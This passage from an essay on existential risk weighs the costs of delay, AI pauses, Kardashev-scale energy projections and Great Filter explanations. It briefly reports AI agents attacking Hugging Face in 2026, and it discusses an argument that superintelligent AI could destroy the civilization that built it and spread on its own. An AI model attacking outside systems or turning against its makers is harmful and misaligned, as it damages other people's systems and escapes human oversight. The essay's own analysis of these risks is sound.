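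The odds could also change from one attempt to the next. Each civilization would use up more of the accessible resources, but might also leave refined metal, better crops and a warning about what went wrong.

### How much a delay costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known argument about what is lost when technological progress is delayed. Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. Bostrom still concludes that standard utilitarians should put safety before speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only part of it. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom's paper was about the loss from delay.

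Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that value, the same expected loss as raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Jehn's 5,000-year recovery would lose only 0.0005%.

This calculation assumes that civilization eventually stops growing. Baum and colleagues show that a delay makes no lasting difference if civilization reaches a fixed maximum size, but leaves it permanently smaller if it is still growing exponentially when it ends. If civilization doubled every thousand years until a fixed end date, a thousand-year delay would halve the total. Bostrom's assumption is more realistic, since nothing can double in size every thousand years for a billion years. Even a civilization spreading at the speed of light would gain territory only in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed.

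The argument also gives the welfare of distant generations full weight. If welfare counts for less the later it occurs, delay becomes much more costly:

| Yearly discount on future welfare | Delay as costly as one extra percentage point of extinction risk |
|---|---|
| None, for a billion years | 10 million years |
| 0.01% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years |
| 1% | 1 year |

Discounting future welfare is hard to defend. At 1% a year, one death today would matter more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Economists have a better reason to discount future income, because future people may be richer and an extra dollar helps a rich person less than a poor one. Alexandrie and Eden point out that someone can discount income for this reason and still give everyone's welfare equal weight.

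But the rows with a discount also apply to people who reject discounting and expect the danger of extinction to continue. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk every year forever, its expected future would be only about a thousand years long, and a ten-year delay would again do as much harm as one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on humanity eventually making itself very safe, because otherwise there may be no astronomical future to protect.

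The argument faces a different challenge on person-affecting views, where only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so a life that never begins is not a loss. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. If safe superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many expected deaths among people now alive as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. On Bostrom's original argument, the loss from a one-year delay is tiny compared with the loss from that added risk.

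This explains how Bostrom could recommend patience in 2003 and find in 2026 that high risks are often worth accepting. In the simplest model in his 2026 paper, launching superintelligence can increase life expectancy even with a 97% chance of catastrophe. For example, a person with 40 years left might live 1,400 years if all went well, and a 3% chance of that gives an average of 42 years. He acknowledges that this model ignores important factors, such as how the benefits are distributed.

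In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said the person-affecting view might be part of a more plausible view, but that he would not argue it is correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper's practical message and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Concern for existing people doesn't necessarily favor speed. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean billions of premature deaths, so even small reductions in the risk could be worth a great deal on a person-affecting view.

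### Slowing down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown gives people more time to make a technology safe but leaves them exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to compare the two effects for superintelligent AI. He guessed that AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he calculated that a year's exposure to natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics adds only 0.003 percentage points, so waiting would clearly be better if these were the only other dangers.

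Future technologies are a stronger reason to hurry, because safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered pathogens or nanotechnology if it arrived first. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new technologies come to about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the one point McAleese expects from safety research. By these figures, a two-year delay would lower the overall risk if it reduced the risk from AI by more than about 0.17 points, for example from 10% to 9.8%.

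The weak part of the calculation is McAleese's guess of one point a year. Safety research could have diminishing returns, or it could depend on experiments with more advanced AI than anyone has yet built. In that case, an early delay would achieve little and a delay near the end would achieve much more. Bostrom's 2026 paper similarly finds that the best strategy is often to reach advanced capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. His plan requires developers to recognize when to pause and be willing to do so.

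AI developers may not be willing to delay deployment until the risk is very low. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more. Safer methods might therefore lead them to deploy AI sooner, which could cancel some of the safety benefit.

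AI companies paused some work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. After another incident in September, it announced a wider pause and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses gave staff time to fix particular security problems. At McAleese's rate, two weeks of extra research would lower the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.04 points, and rival companies could keep working in the meantime.

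Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a longer delay of "an extra year or two". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. That is understandable, because a company that stopped alone for a year could lose its lead to a less careful one. But the extra time therefore depends on agreements that do not yet exist.

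One or two extra years may also help less than it seems. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, advances that would have taken two years now take one. An extra year would then only restore the time safety researchers had lost, unless AI was speeding up their work just as much.

McAleese notes that computer chips would keep getting cheaper during a pause in AI development, so more organizations could afford to build dangerous AI once the pause ended. Slowing chip production as well would reduce this problem but delay other uses of computing.

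A deliberate pause could also turn into permanent stagnation. An authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere might keep its power after the danger had passed, or extend the ban to other science. Governments could reduce this risk by setting an end date in advance, although the date might arrive before anyone had made the technology safe.

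## Projections of human development and the effect of a setback

Estimating how far a catastrophe would set humanity back requires a measure of development. Projections over centuries often use the Kardashev scale, which classifies civilizations by their energy use. This scale makes the length of a delay easy to calculate, but energy use is a poor measure of much that people care about.

### The Kardashev scale

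In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that ranks civilizations by how much power they use. A Type I civilization uses about as much as is available on its planet, a Type II civilization about as much as its star emits, and a Type III civilization a noticeable share of its galaxy's output. Jiang, Feng and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Great Filter* (2022), put the thresholds at 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 watts. These are round numbers, and Earth receives about 1.74 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, 17 times the Type I threshold. The Milky Way puts out about 4 × 10^37 watts, according to Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022), so a Type III civilization here would need only 2.5% of it.

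The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the three types into a continuous scale. With P as power in watts,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

The world uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives K = 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. Each step of 0.1 means ten times as much power, so a Type I civilization (K = 1) would use about 500 times as much as people do now.

### A projected date for Type I

*From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025) projects that humanity could reach Type I by about 2271. Jonathan Jiang works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and has led several papers on the subject. He and Prithwis Das fitted an exponential curve to the world's renewable energy supply, which gave growth of about 4% a year, and assumed that nuclear power would grow by either 1.04% or 1.57% a year.

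Their abstract warns that existential risks "could delay, divert, or even prevent" further progress. (A shorter abstract that Jiang and Das posted with the paper has "may delay or prevent".) They do not connect this warning to AI, pathogens or nanotechnology. They mention AI and nanotechnology only as useful tools, for example in building huge structures in space, and genetic engineering only as a way to keep people healthy. They hope that self-replicating construction machines will speed up progress, but do not discuss the dangers that worried Joy. The projected date assumes that no major catastrophe happens, so it provides no evidence about how likely one is.

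The date also has problems of its own. Jiang and Das ran their simulation with two thresholds for Type I:

| Threshold for Type I | Yearly growth of nuclear power | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 watts | 1.04% | 2944 |
| 10^16 watts | 1.57% | 2636 |
| 2.03 × 10^17 watts | 1.04% | 3235 |
| 2.03 × 10^17 watts | 1.57% | 2271 |

At 1.57% growth, the table has humanity passing the higher threshold 365 years before the lower one, which is impossible if energy use keeps rising. Jiang and Das explain the early date by a higher growth rate, but the rate is the same in both rows. Their published formula gives a more sensible order. With its central values, and without the unspecified extra energy sources it allows for, energy use passes the lower threshold of 10^16 watts in about 2256 and the higher one in about 2331, but neither year is in the table. Nuclear power would supply less than 1% of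 the total by then, so its growth rate should hardly affect the date, yet in the table changing that rate moves the date by centuries.

The higher threshold is physically implausible for a civilization that stays on Earth. Jiang and Das derived it from the sunlight that falls on potentially habitable planets of other sunlike stars, and it exceeds all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Renewable energy on Earth comes almost entirely from sunlight, so it could never supply that much. If people generated that much energy with nuclear power, they would more than double the heat Earth must radiate into space, and the planet would become uninhabitable.

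The dates for Type II are also inconsistent, since the abstract gives 3200 to 3500 and the conclusion gives 2800 to 3200. Jiang and Das base these dates partly on an index that combines energy (35%), computing (25%), the mass of everything people have built (25%) and population (15%). A score of 1 is supposed to mean Type I and a score of 2 Type II. They call energy the main driver, but the index measures energy with Sagan's K, so ten times as much energy adds only 0.035 to the score, while ten times as much computing adds 0.25. If computing capacity grew as fast as they expect data processing to grow, about tenfold every eight years, the score would pass 1 around 2050 and 2 in the early 2080s even if nothing else changed, more than a thousand years before the abstract's dates for Type II.

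Jiang and colleagues (2022) give 2371 as their best estimate for Type I. They assumed that fossil fuel use would peak in 2030 and nearly end by 2050, and they used slower growth in renewable energy, 2.17% a year. Their date implies that total energy use will grow by about 1.8% a year for three and a half centuries. Both dates extend recent growth far beyond the observed period, so a gap of a century between them is not surprising. They are still good enough for a rough calculation of delay.

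### How the earlier papers treat catastrophe

*Avoiding the "Great Filter"* (Jiang, Rosen and Fahy, 2021) argues that humanity entered a "Window of Peril" when it built nuclear weapons and will leave it only by founding lasting colonies beyond Earth. The paper uses the number of transistors on a computer chip to project how soon crewed missions could launch, and concludes that people could land on Mars and some moons of Jupiter and Saturn before 2100. In interviews for Universe Today's *Avoiding the Great Filter*, Philip Rosen listed the threats as climate change, biological warfare, nuclear war and natural disasters, but did not include AI. Self-sufficient colonies would protect people well against most of the threats he listed, but much less against a hostile AI, which could follow them into space.

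Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2022) did include AI in a simulation in *Avoiding the Great Filter*, where they tried to estimate how long civilization would survive each of five dangers. They counted a civilization as destroyed if it could no longer send signals to other stars.

| Danger | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 60 years | Warheads average one megaton, and 100 megatons cause a severe nuclear winter |
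| Climate change | 193 years | The yearly chance of disaster rises from zero at 2°C of warming to 99% at 12°C |
| Asteroids | 1,754 years | The yearly chance of disaster equals the chance that one particular asteroid will hit Earth |
| AI | 40 years | Danger begins when supercomputers can match a detailed simulation of a brain |
| Pandemics | 16 years | The next serious influenza outbreak resembles the one in 1918 |

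The abstract reports only an average survival time of 60 years for nuclear war, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the weapons. If warheads averaged 300 kilotons instead of a megaton, the average would be between 5,000 and 18,600 years, depending on how much explosive power it takes to cause a nuclear winter. The largest war in the famine studies used weapons of only 100 kilotons. The simulation also calculates the chance of war only from the number and power of the weapons, leaving out crises, alliances and false alarms.

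For climate change, the team extrapolated the temperature record, assuming that nobody reduces emissions. They chose 12°C as the upper limit because that much warming would make many regions uninhabitable, but they had no data to support the straight line they drew between 2°C and 12°C. By that line, civilization would have about an 8% chance of ending each year at 2.8°C of warming, which the United Nations projects for 2100 under current policies. None of the climate research discussed earlier supports a risk that high.

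Two of the results seem to come from mistakes about what a probability refers to. The figure of 1,754 years is 1 divided by 0.057%, which is NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid Bennu will hit Earth at any time up to 2300. The simulation applies this chance to each single year. For pandemics, the team used a very low estimate of how contagious the 1918 influenza was, with each patient infecting 1.03 others. Such a virus would infect about 6% of the population, and the simulation apparently uses this 6% as the yearly chance that an outbreak begins, giving an average wait of 16 years. If each patient infected 1.8 others, a more usual estimate for 1918, the same method would predict an outbreak almost every year.

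The 40 years for AI is how long the team expected it to take for the fastest supercomputers to have enough power to simulate a human brain down to its molecules, not a survival time. They did not estimate the chance that AI would then cause a catastrophe, and they doubted that it would have reached human-level intelligence even then. The power to simulate a brain is now a poor test of danger, because since 2022 AI companies have built systems that do much of the work of AI research without simulating brains.

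Jiang and colleagues left out error margins because they lacked the information to calculate them. The five numbers also describe different events, so they can't be used to rank the dangers. For example, expecting an influenza outbreak in 16 years and a nuclear war in 60 does not make pandemics the greater threat.

### The Great Filter

The title of these papers refers to the Great Filter, an idea the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the 1990s. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, even though the universe has an enormous number of stars. Hanson inferred that something must nearly always prevent lifeless matter from developing into a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The obstacle could be an early step, such as the origin of life, or a late one that humanity has yet to face.

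The Filter's position matters for human prospects. If life almost never begins, humanity has already been very lucky and may have a good future. If civilizations like ours are common but nearly all fail soon after reaching our stage, ours will probably fail too. Finding life elsewhere would therefore, oddly, be bad news. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) adds that the news would be worse the closer that life had come to human civilization. The ruins of an industrial city would suggest that industrial civilizations tend to die, while bacteria that had arisen independently on Mars would suggest only that life starts easily.

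Jiang and Das use "Great Filters" loosely to mean existential risks in general. Hanson's definition is much stricter, and a setback could not meet it. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so a civilization that lost 10,000 years to a collapse would still have plenty of time to spread across it.

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposed that AI is the Filter in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024). He argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on other planets, so a civilization would typically build superintelligent AI while it still lived on one planet. If such AI usually destroyed the civilizations that built it, technological civilizations might last less than 200 years, and very few would exist at the same time. For example, if one arose in the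 galaxy every century and each lasted 200 years, there would be about two at any moment, probably too far apart to notice each other.

An AI capable of destroying its makers, however, might survive them and build power stations and spacecraft of its own. Astronomers would then be looking for a civilization of machines instead of living beings. AI would explain the silence only if it usually destroyed itself as well, or had no goal of expanding.

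Sotos quotes Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be the Great Filter: virtually all advanced civilizations discover it, and its discovery almost always leads to existential disaster. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) objects that scientists know of no single cause that would be so reliably lethal on virtually every habitable planet. Even gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions in space that may come closest, probably don't qualify. AI might destroy nine civilizations out of ten, and so be a grave danger to humanity, yet still leave enough survivors to fill the galaxy.

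Sotos thinks widespread biotechnology could meet this demanding standard. In his earlier example, a million people are able to end civilization, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. After 56,000 years, only one civilization in 10^24 would still be sending signals, and 10^24 is roughly the number of stars in the visible universe. But this assumes that the danger stays constant for all that time. About a third of civilizations would survive the first thousand years, and the calculation would no longer apply to any that had found a good defense by then.

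*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the Filter ahead of humanity is instead depopulation, which is similar to what Spears and Geruso worry about with low birth rates. The silence may also need less explanation than it seems to, because civilizations that didn't try hard to make contact could easily miss one another. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) concludes that a Type I civilization in our galaxy would have to broadcast and search continuously for at least a couple of decades to have much success.

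The failure to detect alien civilizations is very weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because astronomers would also find none if life almost never began, and humanity is the only known technological civilization. Garrett's argument offers some support to someone who already thinks AI is likely to destroy its makers, but the case that AI is dangerous has to be based on how AI works.

### A worked setback

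Suppose that world energy use starts at 2 × 10^13 watts and grows by 2.43% a year. It reaches the usual Type I threshold of 10^16 watts after

ln 500 ÷ ln 1.0243 ≈ 259 years

or in about 2285, close to the date that Jiang and Das give. Now suppose that a catastrophe removes 90% of energy use, which lowers K from 0.73 to 0.63. If growth then resumes at the old rate, regaining the lost ground takes

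ln 10 ÷ ln 1.0243 ≈ 96 years

The delay is the same whether the catastrophe happens tomorrow or in 2200, because at this rate any tenfold increase takes 96 years. If the survivors managed only a tenth of the old growth rate until they regained their previous level of development, the delay would be about 950 years.

A setback that delays human development also leaves more time for a worse catastrophe to occur. Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If, purely for illustration, every century carried that risk, the chance of surviving t years would be (5/6)^(t/100).

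| Energy use lost | Growth during recovery | Delay | Years to Type I | Chance of getting there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 259 | 62% |
| 50% | 2.43% | 29 years | 288 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 96 years | 355 | 52% |
| 99% | 2.43% | 192 years | 451 | 44% |
| 90% | 0.243% | 950 years | 1,208 | 11% |

The speed of recovery matters more than the size of the loss. A 99% loss of energy use followed by a quick recovery causes a drop of 18 percentage points, compared with 51 points for a 90% loss followed by a slow recovery.

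These figures hold only if survivors recover at all, and even the quick recovery may be optimistic. If energy use fell because 90% of people died, the population would have to grow back. At 2% a year, about as fast as the world's population has ever grown, this would take 116 years. For energy use to recover in 96 years, each person would have to use more energy than before the setback.

The assumption that the danger stays the same during the recovery is much more doubtful. Most of Ord's one-in-six risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and a society without laboratories or chip factories could create neither. If the survivors faced only natural risks, at no more than the 1 in 87,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated, even a 950-year delay would reduce the chance of reaching Type I by less than one percentage point. The survivors would still develop the dangerous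 technologies later, but the original 259 years already include that period.

The truth probably lies between these cases and depends on what caused the setback. Survivors of a nuclear war might still have thousands of warheads and people who knew how to use them. But after an ordinary pandemic, the disease might die out while research stopped for a generation, so the setback could delay human development by a century without greatly reducing its chance of continuing.

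Faster growth would also shorten setbacks. If AI raised the growth of energy use to 10% a year, Type I would be 65 years away, and making up a 90% loss would take 24 years. But recovery would be that fast only if the AI and the factories it depends on survived the catastrophe. The projections by Jiang and his co-authors leave out catastrophes. They also leave out faster growth from AI, because they extend growth from a period when people did nearly all the research.

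### Whether energy use measures progress

The first problem with measuring development by energy use is that it ignores gains in efficiency. Universe Today's *When Will Humanity Become a Type I Civilization?* calls the scale "a very blunt tool", because people can keep advancing technologically without using more energy, as they have with low-power computing. An LED lamp gives as much light as an old-fashioned bulb for a small fraction of the electricity, yet a country that replaced all its old bulbs with LEDs would get a slightly lower rating under Sagan's formula.

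A civilization might also have good reasons to stop short of Type I. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover about half of the Earth's surface, land and sea, to supply 10^16 watts. If people generated the same power from nuclear fuel, the waste heat would warm the surface by roughly 4°C, according to the estimate Freitas used for his replicators. Reaching Type I could therefore be an environmental disaster unless industry moved into space.

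Energy use also doesn't show who benefits from it. The K value falls by 0.1 whether nine-tenths of humanity dies and the rest live as before, or everyone survives on a tenth of the energy. A permanent world tyranny could reach Type I by the projected date, and an AI that killed everyone and then covered the planet with power stations would reach it earlier.

Energy is a better measure of sudden losses than of slow gains. A rise in K need not mean that anyone is better off, and people can thrive for decades with little growth in energy use if they use it well. But a sharp fall in K would almost certainly mean a disaster. Greater efficiency could not make up for losing 90% of the energy supply within a few years, because food production, water supply and hospitals would fail long before engineers had redesigned them to run on less.
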